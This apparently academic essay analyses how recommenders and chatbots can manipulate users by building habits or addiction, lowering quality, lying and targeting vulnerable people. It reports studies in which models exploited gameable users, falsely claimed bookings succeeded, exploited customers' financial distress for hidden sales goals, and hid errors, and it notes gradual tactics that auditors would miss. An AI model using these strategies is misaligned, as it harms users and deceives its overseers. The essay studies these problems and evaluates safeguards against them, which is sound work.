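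Curmei and colleagues model hedonic adaptation with a pull back to a baseline. If the rating in this example also closes 10 per cent of the gap back to 2 each period, the two pulls balance at 5. The user then rates the nth serving of B at 5 − 3 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, which stays below A's rating, so serving B never gives a higher total rating than serving A. With any return rate below the exposure rate, B would eventually give the higher total. At a return rate of 1 per cent, it would do so from H = 18. With a 10 per cent exposure rate, the models with and without the pull to baseline both predict a rating of 2.6 at the second serving, so a system could not tell from its first two servings whether B would eventually give the higher total.

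A model of addiction can keep the habit stock S but have it also lower the value of everything in the user's life by 2S. The user then rates B at 2 + S, A at 5 − 2S and leaving the platform at 4 − 2S. Successive ratings of B are 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching 4. A user who has never had B rates A at 5, so a system scored on ratings never serves B.

Many platforms measure use instead, which depends on how much higher the user rates staying than leaving. For B, this difference is (2 + S) − (4 − 2S), or 3S − 2, which gives −2, 1, 2.5 and 3.25 over four periods, a total of 4.75. For A, it is always 1, a total of 4. A system scored on this difference therefore hooks the user on B when H is at least 4. In the long run, the user rates B at 4, lower than the 5 they gave A at the start, but stays because their rating of leaving has fallen to 0.

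The pull does not show the harm because 2S cancels when we subtract one rating from the other. In the habit example, if leaving is always worth 4, the pulls of A and B are the same as in the addiction example. A system that learned only from use could not distinguish a habit that raises the user's ratings to 8 from an addiction that lowers them to 4. This is Pollak's problem of unconditional preferences again. The example assumes that the user stays for the first serving even though leaving would be better, perhaps because friends are on the platform or the next video starts automatically.

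To model adaptive preferences, suppose the user's rating is 5 + quality − aspiration. A has a quality of 5, B a quality of 2, and the user's aspiration starts at 5. Each period, aspiration moves halfway to the quality the user just received. Under B, the ratings are 2, 3.5, 4.25 and 4.63, approaching the 5 that A gets every period. The user ends up about as satisfied with B as with A, but never more satisfied, so a system scored only on ratings would not switch from A to B.

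If B also saves the operator 1 per period and the system's reward includes the saving, switching to B increases the total reward when H is at least 6. Over six periods, the lost ratings total 5.91 and the savings total 6. Lowering quality gradually, by 0.5 per period, would eventually reduce total ratings by the same amount, but no single rating would fall below 4, so an auditor who looked for sudden drops in satisfaction would miss the decline.

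Finally, suppose the system misdescribes B, so that the user rates it at 8. After each period there is a one-half chance that the user sees B accurately and rates everything at 2 from then on. The expected ratings over four periods are 8, 5, 3.5 and 2.75. Lying throughout therefore earns an expected total of 16.5 over three periods, which is more than the 15 from A, but 19.25 over four periods, which is less than the 20 from A.

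| Human model | Expected score from B, periods 1 to 4 | Long-run score | When always-B beats always-A | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | Never | None |
| Habit | 2, 5, 6.5, 7.25 | 8 | H of 4 or more | Promote |
| Exposure | 2, 2.6, 3.14, 3.63 | 8 | H of 17 or more | Promote |
| Exposure with an equal pull back | 2, 2.6, 3.08, 3.46 | 5 | Never | None |
| Addiction, scored on ratings | 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 | 4 | Never | None |
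| Addiction, scored on pull (A scores 1) | −2, 1, 2.5, 3.25 | 4 | H of 4 or more | Hook |
| Adaptation, including the saving | 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.63 | 6 | H of 6 or more | Withhold |
| False belief | 8, 5, 3.5, 2.75 | 2 | H of 3 or less | Deceive |

### Different models, different manipulation

Carroll and colleagues showed that a longer horizon can remove one incentive to influence people and create another. In the example, extending the horizon from three periods to four would stop a system that had learned one human model from lying throughout, but would make a system that had learned another start building habits in people. A designer who doesn't know which model the system has learned therefore cannot tell whether the extension makes it safer.

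A longer horizon can also help someone who is already addicted. Suppose the stock has reached 2, so the user rates B at 4 and A at 1. If the system switches to A permanently, A's rating rises from 1 to 3, 4, 4.5 and so on. Continuing with B gives a higher total rating over seven periods, but switching gives a slightly higher total over eight. A short-sighted system scored on ratings would therefore maintain an existing addiction, even though it would never create this one itself.

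*Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, argues that chatbot training still relies on people's preferences within single sessions. If so, the example suggests that such training is more likely to produce deception than deliberate habit-building.

Comparing only two plans misses some manipulation. A planner that can choose when to lie serves A honestly until the last period or two and then lies, because little time remains for discovery to reduce its score. This gains 3 points at any horizon, provided the planner knows when the relationship will end. If each period instead has a fixed chance of being the last, lying throughout beats honesty only when the chance of continuing is below two-thirds. The relationship then lasts less than three periods on average, which is more typical of a shop's website than of a companion app.

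Under adaptation, it also matters whether the system can choose when to lower quality. A system could provide low quality once, which lowers aspiration to 3.5, then return to high quality, which the user would now rate at 6.5 and then 5.75. With the saving of 1, these three periods earn 15.25, against 15 for constant high quality. The planner that switched permanently to B needed six periods to profit. This model therefore predicts occasional periods of low quality as well as permanent low quality.

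If the system can tell users apart, the models also differ in which users they predict it would manipulate. Suppose the habit's strength is k instead of 3, so that B's rating approaches 2 + 2k. Promoting B would then never benefit the system for users whose k is 1.5 or less, so it would promote B only to people who form habits easily. A deceptive system would target people who are slow to notice. If the chance of discovery each period were one in ten instead of one half, lying throughout would benefit the system in interactions of up to 16 periods. A system that withholds quality would gain most from people whose aspirations fall fastest.

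All these predictions depend on what the system has learned about people, which may be wrong. A system that had learned the exposure rule but not the pull back would serve B for 17 periods to users whose tastes do drift back. It would collect about 70 points instead of 85. The manipulation would fail by the system's own measure but could still harm the users, who would spend those 17 periods with content they liked less.

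### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study a less artificial case, political recommendation, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They ask when a recommender would change users' opinions to get more clicks. They call user tampering "learnable" when the system can affect a user's later preferences and would gain reward by doing so. A system "exploits" user tampering when it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not change later preferences.

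This definition is narrower than the influence incentive of Carroll and colleagues, which also covers side effects. If a recommender shows left-wing posts only because the user already clicks on them, it doesn't exploit user tampering, even if the posts strengthen the user's views. In the A-and-B example, serving B to build a habit counts as user tampering, because the system would have served A if the user's tastes were fixed.

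Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a recommender would learn to tamper with simulated users. Each user receives 30 posts from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and has a separate probability of clicking on each kind. The "strong left" user, for example, starts by clicking on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others. The recommender's only inputs are how many posts of each kind it has shown and how many the user has clicked on. It receives a reward of 1 for each click.

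In the human model, seeing a post from the opposing side multiplies a left-wing or right-wing user's probability of clicking on posts from their own side by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 75 per cent. The change never fades, and nothing else in the model changes users.

The trained recommender used a three-part strategy with left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the posts, it showed mainly centrist and left-wing ones and learned from the user's response. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on. It then showed mainly left-wing posts, which the user had become more eager to see. It used the reverse strategy with right-wing users. It did not change the centrist user's preferences because it had no way to do so under the human model. The same strategies appeared with four kinds of user who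 had not taken part in training.

A rough calculation shows why the system gives up so many clicks. Suppose every right-wing post multiplies the strong-left user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1. Showing 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing posts first would get 0.7 clicks and raise the probability to its maximum, so the remaining 23 left-wing posts would get 17.25, for a total of 17.95. With a factor of 1.02, the strategy would fail because showing the first right-wing post would lose 0.3 clicks and gain only about 0.23 over the next 29 posts.

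Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simple rule that chose posts at random for the first third of the sequence, then showed only posts from the source with the best record. It earned about as many clicks as the trained recommender. Tampering therefore brought little extra reward in their setting, but every training run still produced a recommender that tampered. Some of the simple rule's success may have been accidental, because random posts include some from the opposing side.

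Other human models would remove the reason to show people posts they dislike. Under the exposure rule, right-wing posts would move a left-wing user to the right. Under Dean and Morgenstern's biased assimilation, a left-wing post and its exact opposite have the same effect on the user's views, so the system could polarise the user with posts they enjoy, without losing clicks. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, where users chose their preferences, the recommender influenced them by narrowing what they expected to see.

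Kasirzadeh and Evans took the assumption that opposing posts polarise people from research on social media users, and they acknowledge that they greatly simplified it. In the later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, a more conservative feed barely changed Democrats' views, which gives the assumption little support. The simulation is good evidence that a recommender will find this strategy when people respond this way, but it is not evidence that many people do.

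*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) also predicts polarisation, but through the opposite strategy. In its simulation of 100 users over 30 steps, the system shows more of a type of content to users with a stronger interest in it. A diversity setting trades engagement against polarisation. An auditor who searched a platform's records for the strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a run of unpopular posts followed by popular ones, would find nothing wrong with this system.

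Users may also respond to being influenced. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) gives each user an innate opinion that recommendations can shift. A user who gradually cuts back returns fully to that opinion but eventually leaves the platform. A more flexible user can limit the shift while still clicking at a moderate rate. A system that modelled such users would have to account for losing future reward if it pushed them too far, much as it does through discovery in the false-belief example.

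### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

An AI can manipulate people without changing their tastes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained safety-tuned language models on ratings from simulated users. In most experiments, one copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, played the chatbot and another played the user. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process.

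| Setting | Assumption about the user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit and rewards it immediately | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Dislikes errors but cannot see that the booking failed | Claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice | Is unsure about a risky action, but enjoys it if they take it | Leave out the drawbacks |
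| Politics | Likes agreement | Agree with extreme views |

Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to people, such as changes in their values. The booking user resembles the false-belief example, while the therapy user has fixed preferences that favour short-term comfort. Only the advice setting lets the chatbot affect what happens to the user between ratings. Even there, the user's later ratings reflect a good experience rather than a change in preferences, and Williams and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to turn out so well.

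They then mixed two kinds of therapy user: "gameable" users, who reward harmful encouragement, and users who reward sound advice. Notes in the chatbot's memory described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the therapist, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and to treat everyone else appropriately.

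This targeting would be hard to detect from the average rating. Suppose 2 per cent of users are gameable and rate encouragement at 9 and honest advice at 4, while other users rate them at 2 and 7. The average rating is 2.14 if everyone gets encouragement and 6.94 if everyone gets honest advice. Encouraging only the gameable users raises it to 7.04, a gain of just 0.1 over honest advice for everyone. Williams and colleagues also found that the model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

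Describing some users as gullible might seem to have told the chatbot what to do, so they also tried other cues, with equal numbers of both kinds of user:

- When the only difference in the notes was a liking for red or blue, the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible ones, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
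- With no notes and only faint hints in the user's message, it struggled to tell users apart after one exchange but had no trouble with two.
- When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, it had to learn from their replies. It gave harmful responses in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

These tests show that a chatbot can learn which users to target without a label that explains why. They do not show that it could find a 2 per cent minority from faint hints. With the ratings above, encouraging a user raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. A weak cue is enough to cross that threshold if half of users are gameable, but if only 2 per cent are, the cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users.

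The chatbot's written reasoning almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user, even when it included a plan to manipulate them. Williams and colleagues suggest that training on rewards distorted the reasoning, and caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The reasoning is therefore weak evidence about the chatbot's human model, and the chatbot's treatment of users with different traits is stronger evidence.

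The experiments provide little evidence about long horizons. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. They attributed this to their training method and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective. Since the users in these experiments don't form habits or acquire new tastes, the experiments could not have produced the slow promotion of B that is worthwhile over 4 or 17 periods.

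In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings to see which models exploit gameable users most. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and made half of the simulated users gameable. They then measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users.

| Setting | How the model could recognise gameable users | Correlation between model size and exploitation |
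|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Notes on their character | −0.84 |
| Advice | A message that seeks validation | 0.81 |
| Politics | A message that sounds ideologically entrenched | 0.72 |

Larger models exploited users less in the therapy setting but more in the other two. Further tests traced this difference to features such as the therapist role and cues that the model had to infer. In therapy, larger models often found replies that did not encourage harm but that gameable users still rated highly.

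The training method also affects which manipulation a system learns. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so training could reinforce only behaviour the model already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from 160 conversations, which gave a rare harmful reply more chance to influence training. Two systems trained with identical users can therefore learn different manipulation because they try different replies, so a human model alone can only partly predict what a system will do. Results from language models this small also may not carry over to much larger ones.

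### Crowds, customers and real users

How a developer collects feedback also affects whom a system can target. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), language models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for 20 simulated people with fixed personas. These people saw two messages at a time, and training reinforced the one that most of them preferred. A message that appealed only to a gullible minority would lose, so this design favours deception that works on many people at once. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that a model that knows nothing about a paid rater cannot exploit that person's particular weaknesses.

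One of El and Zou's training methods also taught the model to predict what each persona would think of both messages, which amounts to training an explicit human model. The table gives the percentage of messages that contained false claims before and after training with this method.

| Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Llama, sales pitches | 2.28 | 2.60 |
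| Qwen, social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Llama, social media posts | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Deception increased in three of these four cases and fell in the other. The simulated people judged each message once and had no later chance to discover a lie, so this human model resembles the false-belief example with a horizon of one period. El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches, and the participants preferred the trained model's version in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. False claims cannot explain most of that advantage, because they appeared in fewer than 3 per cent of the pitches.

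Meta has trained a chatbot on reactions from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart emoji, as about 0.1 per cent of replies did. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. Han and colleagues then trained new versions to write replies that the model predicted were more likely to receive a heart, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

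In a live test, the version with the strongest heart reward received 28 per cent more hearts than a version without that reward. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When Han and colleagues gave the heart prediction too much weight, the model learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

This human model predicts immediate reactions. It takes in up to ten turns of conversation but has no variable for how earlier conversations changed the person, so it cannot represent a user who tires of affectionate goodbyes or comes to depend on them. The live test shows that training on predicted approval can increase real approval, but not that users' preferences changed or that the chatbot targeted particular users.

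Repeated contact with a chatbot may change people even without personalisation. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) asked 992 people to seek advice from a chatbot daily for five days. They attributed several of the changes in how people interacted with it mainly to repeated exposure rather than to personalisation.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender that learns by reinforcement from users' own behaviour. In a live test, this increased watch time by 0.61 per cent, compared with 0.54 per cent when the system learned from a model that predicted users' reactions. The report argues that real feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking because it directly reflects what users prefer. Real feedback does prevent a system from exploiting the errors of a simulated user, but the system can still gain by changing real users, who can form habits,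 lower their aspirations or come to believe something false.

Targeted manipulation can arise without training on feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models hidden sales goals that conflicted with the advice each model gave without one. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

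Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to do so. To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues compared each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite (for example, that money was not an issue). Across the nine open models, a direct instruction to pursue the goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money troubles than for those without. The difference for distress was 6.7 points.

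Customers who said they did not understand the subject showed the reverse, with a difference of −3.4 points. This is surprising if the models exploit people more when they would be slow to discover a lie, but Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as exploitative only if it used the customer's stated situation as a reason or as pressure. A reply that left out the better option would not have counted, even though that may be the easiest way to mislead someone who knows little about the choice.

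## Which safeguards survive a wrong human model?

Designers can rarely inspect a system's model of people, so a safeguard is most useful if it still works when that model is wrong. Many proposals change what the system maximises, and each relies on its own assumptions about how people change. Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy for each of several objectives in the same small examples. Three of the examples involve a system that can convert Bob to conspiracy theories, one that can serve a reader clickbait, and one that can push Derek, the reluctant poet, into a life he would hate.

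| What the system maximises | Bob | The reader | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings over a long horizon, as the person gives them | Converts him | Serves news, then clickbait at the last step | Leaves him alone |
| The next rating only | Leaves him alone | Serves clickbait | Pushes him into poetry |
| Ratings by the person's initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Serves clickbait | Pushes him into poetry |
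| Ratings by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Serves clickbait | Pushes him into poetry |
| Only gains that every possible self accepts | Leaves him alone | Serves news | Leaves him alone |

### Looking less far ahead

A shorter horizon prevents manipulation that lowers the system's reward at first and raises it later, such as building a habit or converting Bob. It therefore relies on a human model in which influence initially lowers reward.

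Clickbait can earn a high rating now but lower the ratings that follow. Suppose a trusting reader rates clickbait at 8 and news at 5. Clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned, which lowers those ratings to 0 and 1, and one news item restores trust. A system that counts only the next rating serves clickbait to a trusting reader and news to a disillusioned one, so it alternates between the two and averages 4.5. Serving only news would average 5. A system that looks two steps ahead starts with news, but it still serves clickbait at the end if it knows when the relationship will finish.

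A short horizon also does not prevent deception within a single task, as when the software agent hid its error messages. Designers may not know how far ahead a system effectively looks. If a company trains recommenders to win the next click but keeps whichever version retains the most users after a month, the company selects for effects a month ahead, even though no version plans that far.

### Holding people to their first preferences

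Scoring every step by the preferences a person had at the start implicitly assumes that preferences never change. In the clickbait example, the trusting reader rated clickbait 8, so the system predicts a score of 8 at every step and serves only clickbait. The real reader rates everything after the first item at 0.

This objective can also lock in a habit. The coffee drinker with a habit stock of 20 wants 10 cups a week. After three weeks without coffee, the stock would fall to 2.5 and the drinker would want fewer than 5 cups. An assistant that had measured the drinker's preferences beforehand would still try to supply 10. Measuring again might not help, because a drinker who accepted the coffee would rebuild the habit and go back to asking for 10 cups.

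Carroll and colleagues give the more serious example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when developers learn his reward function, the chatbot has an incentive to encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

Derek's case shows that this objective can also drive someone away from the preferences it serves. A better model of his beliefs might not prevent this, because Derek wants to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. He could know exactly how life as a poet would turn out and still choose it.

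### Comparing with "natural" change

People also change without any help from AI, and a designer may want to allow for that. One objective scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

Someone has to estimate those probabilities. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues describe an ideal in which users know about all the available content and fully control how their own preferences develop. Nobody can collect data on such users, so the paper instead uses a recommender that picks items at random. Random selection serves no goal and doesn't give users a skewed idea of what content exists.

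This is a reasonable baseline for the users in their simulation, whose tastes adapt to the feed they expect. It would also suit people whose tastes always return to the same point, but it works badly for people who come to like whatever they see. Suppose a user's tastes are 0 for sport and 0.8 for music, each item moves those tastes a tenth of the way towards it, and the platform's library is 70 per cent sport and 30 per cent music.

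| Random items seen | Expected taste for sport | Expected taste for music |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Under this human model, the user's tastes match the library after 50 items, so whoever stocks the library decides which changes in taste count as natural. A recommender evaluated against this baseline would score higher by serving sport to someone who came for music, and its designers would class the resulting change as natural.

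Even correctly forecasting how Derek's preferences would change naturally doesn't protect him. If the assistant leaves him alone, he never tries poetry and never learns to dislike it, so his natural preferences always favour pushing him into it. Similarly, if the clickbait reader sees only news, he stays trusting and continues to rate clickbait highly.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule. The system may maximise the person's ratings as they are given, but only with policies that keep every sequence of cognitive states exactly as likely as it would be if the system did nothing. If the human model is right, this rules out influence by definition. In most of their examples, the rule also permits only inaction.

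### Ignoring one causal path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes letting a system affect preferences but giving it no reward for doing so. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if designers find it hard to specify how it should be and deliberate action can easily damage it. A user's preferences are one example.

They start with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A recommendation can earn clicks directly, because the user likes the item, or indirectly, by changing the user's tastes and therefore later clicks. The system has an incentive to control tastes if a chain of arrows leads from its action through tastes to its reward. A path-specific objective cuts that chain when it scores an action:

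score of an action = reward if the system takes the action but tastes develop as they would have under a default action

Suppose a political video would get 3 clicks today and change users' tastes so that a similar video gets 6 tomorrow. Without that change, tomorrow's video would get only 3. Music would get 4 clicks each day and leave tastes alone. An ordinary system chooses politics because it gets 9 clicks in total, while music gets 8. The path-specific objective leaves out the 3 extra clicks that come from changing tastes, so politics scores 6 and the system chooses music.

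A system with a path-specific objective can still respond to changes that it did not try to cause. In one example, a robot is fetching ice cream and a person blocks the short route beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the water and takes the short route. A robot with a path-specific objective goes the long way round, but it takes the short route if the person falls in by accident. A recommender built this way would not try to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it would serve him conspiracy theories if he had already found them elsewhere.

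Experiments generally can't measure this score over more than one step, because it combines two histories. Researchers would need to observe a user who had watched the political video, with all its other consequences, but whose tastes had developed as if they had watched music instead. A simulator can calculate the score, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator's human model.

The causal diagram can also be wrong. If designers mark tastes but not beliefs as delicate, the system can still gain by lying. If they mark both, the system gains nothing when a truthful correction improves someone's later choices, so an assistant would have no incentive to tell the diner that the oysters are safe.

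Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended side effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in any topic they see. The method slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But preferences drifted even when the recommender chose topics at random. An accurate recommender makes them drift faster because it repeats topics that users already like. If exposure changes preferences, a system can reshape them even if it gains nothing from doing so.

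Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think critically amid influences from many directions. But in the experiment on X, an algorithmic feed shifted some political views within seven weeks, which is a reason to test that assumption before relying on it.

### Approval from every possible self

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective called ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π passes the first test if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

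expected total of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) under π ≥ expected total of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) under inaction

The system chooses a Pareto-efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one self's standards and at least as good by every other self's.

Suppose a beginner rates a lesson at 6 and free time at 5, and the advanced student they could become rates them at 9 and 5. Both rate the lesson above free time, so a tutor using ParetoUD teaches. If the beginner rated the lesson at 4, the tutor would do nothing, however much the advanced student valued lessons.

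Because of that veto, inaction is often the only option left. Natural Bob rates conspiracy theories far below inaction, so the system cannot show him any. Tired Diana's objections likewise rule out every nudge to exercise. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is conservative, and suggest that if no action passes, designers might reconsider whether to build the system.

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the test, which makes alignment trivial. This is true of the first test, but inaction fails the Pareto efficiency test whenever another policy is better for one self and no worse for the rest. Disagreement between selves is the more serious problem, and it becomes more likely as the list of possible selves grows.

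ParetoUD withstands some errors that make other objectives fail. It compares each self's total only with another total from the same self, so adding 100 to all of one self's ratings doesn't change the result. A designer therefore doesn't need to know whether the trained opera listener is happier than the untrained one. If ratings depend only on what the system does, the result for a fixed plan is also the same whether people change quickly or slowly.

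The system does need the right list of selves. Suppose lessons make some students anxious, and an anxious student would rate a lesson at 1. If the human model leaves out anxiety, the system will approve lessons it should reject, and if the model wrongly includes anxiety, the system will block lessons that everyone would welcome.

### Limiting how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran think influence is unavoidable, so they try to govern it instead. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, has the system maximise an estimate of the person's well-being subject to five constraints. Each has a weakness:

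| Constraint | What it asks of the system | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit conflict between short-term wants, goals, identity and values | The system weakens the values instead of restraining the wants |
| Reflective endorsement | Produce a history that the person still supports at the end | The system has changed the person who gives the verdict |
| Bounded influence | Keep preferences close to where a baseline policy would have left them | The human model underestimates how quickly tastes move |
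| Epistemic integrity | Avoid increasing factual errors that shape preferences | The system misjudges what the person believes |
| Empowerment | Preserve the person's options when preferences are uncertain | The system is too confident that it knows them |

One constraint can rule out a change that another permits. Bob would endorse his conversion on reflection once converted, but the conversion might break the limit on influence or, if it depended on false claims, the rule on factual errors. Withholding options so that people stop wanting them would conflict with empowerment.

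Bounded influence has the most developed formula:

Σₜ distance(average θₜ under the policy, average θₜ under the baseline) ≤ B

where B is the influence budget. Suppose the full distance from a user's taste to an item is 1, and the system believes that each showing closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap when it really closes 10 per cent. Over ten showings, it expects to use 0.53 of its budget but actually uses 4.14, almost eight times as much.

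The averages can also hide large changes. Under biased assimilation, a feed might push a political moderate far to the left or far to the right with equal probability. The average outcome would still be moderate, so the formula would record little or no influence. Measuring the distance between the full distributions of outcomes would detect the change, but the system would have to predict those distributions correctly.

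Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the baseline, the budget and the measures of conflict and error. They suggest that the baseline for an educational system could be a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already heading towards addiction or violence. So someone must decide which existing preferences deserve protection from the AI and which the AI may help to change.

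### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. Expected-utility theory describes how to satisfy preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable, so it can't settle whether Bob's conversion was an improvement. They think learned rewards can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can weigh quality against cost, but that a broader assistant should follow standards that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in it would negotiate.

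Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose a way to stop a system from steering people towards easier requests. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 9 for an easy job and 4 for a hard one. If it adds up rewards across jobs, it gains by persuading the user to ask for easy ones. Under their proposal, the system would compare plans only when they involve the same requests at the same times. It would try to do each job well, but would have no preference between a day of easy jobs and a day of hard ones.

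A designer could extend this idea to changing preferences, so that the system compared ways of serving natural Bob but did not prefer one version of Bob to the other. The system could still convert him by accident, as it could under the path-specific objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to engineer such incomplete preferences at scale.

Some role standards depend much less on a human model than others. An auditor doesn't need to know how habits form to check whether an assistant lied, but checking whether it made users dependent requires a theory of dependence and evidence about what those users would otherwise have done. Rules about actions, such as a ban on lying, are therefore less vulnerable to a wrong human model. But they can miss slow changes in which each action looks harmless, such as a feed that narrows slightly every week.

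Negotiation still requires judging which changes are acceptable. A doctor, a developer and a user may disagree about what a good assistant should do when someone wants to abandon a diet. Their views may also depend on the institutions they have lived with, as East and West Germans' views on the state did. People who negotiate standards after decades of using AI assistants might accept forms of influence they would once have rejected.

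### Planning with several human models

A system could hedge by considering several human models at once. Recall the choice between content A and B, where B eventually became more popular under the habit model but not under fixed tastes. Suppose the system must commit to one kind of content and isn't sure which model is right:

| Horizon | Gain from B if it forms a habit | Loss from B if tastes are fixed | Confidence in the habit model needed to choose B |
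|---|---|---|---|
| 4 periods | 0.75 | 12 | More than 94% |
| 20 periods | 48 | 60 | More than 56% |

A system that averages over the two models needs to be almost certain before it promotes B over four periods, but only slightly more than 50% confident over 20 periods. A system that plans for the worst case serves A at both horizons. Worst-case planning is safer here, but it protects people only if at least one of the models it considers is close to the truth.

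Predicting past data accurately is not enough to justify trusting a single model. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied simulated robots that plan by searching for actions that score well on a reward model learned from people's comparisons. Searching harder reduced performance on the true objective by up to 76 per cent, although the reward model still predicted 75 to 97 per cent of unseen comparisons correctly. In one task, the robot failed to open a drawer in all 20 runs, while the policy its search started from succeeded in all 10 of its runs. The search had found plans that the reward model scored wrongly.

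Their remedy limits the search according to how much the reward model's errors vary across plans. In two tasks it kept 86 to 94 per cent of the starting policy's performance. The preferences in these robot tasks were fixed, but a recommender could have the same problem if its human model is accurate for ordinary feeds and its planner searches for unusual ones.

*UBP2* (2026) comes closer to planning with several models. It uses groups of learned models for rewards, for how the world responds and for long-run value, and measures uncertainty by the disagreement within each group. It learns faster by using that uncertainty to choose informative behaviour for people to compare. The same approach would be risky for a system that learns how people change, because the system could experiment on users where it knows least about the effects. A cautious version would rate a plan lower when the models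 disagree about its effects.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores the opposite strategy, in which designers influence people so that their feedback better fits the model an algorithm assumes. This may be harmless when it means teaching raters how to compare two robot movements. But if a recommender changed users' tastes to fit its model, its predictions would improve because the users had changed.

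Hedging over human models also does not settle whose ratings should count. If every model on the list predicts that Bob would be content as a conspiracy theorist, a system that maximises his ratings over a long horizon will turn him into one, even under worst-case planning.
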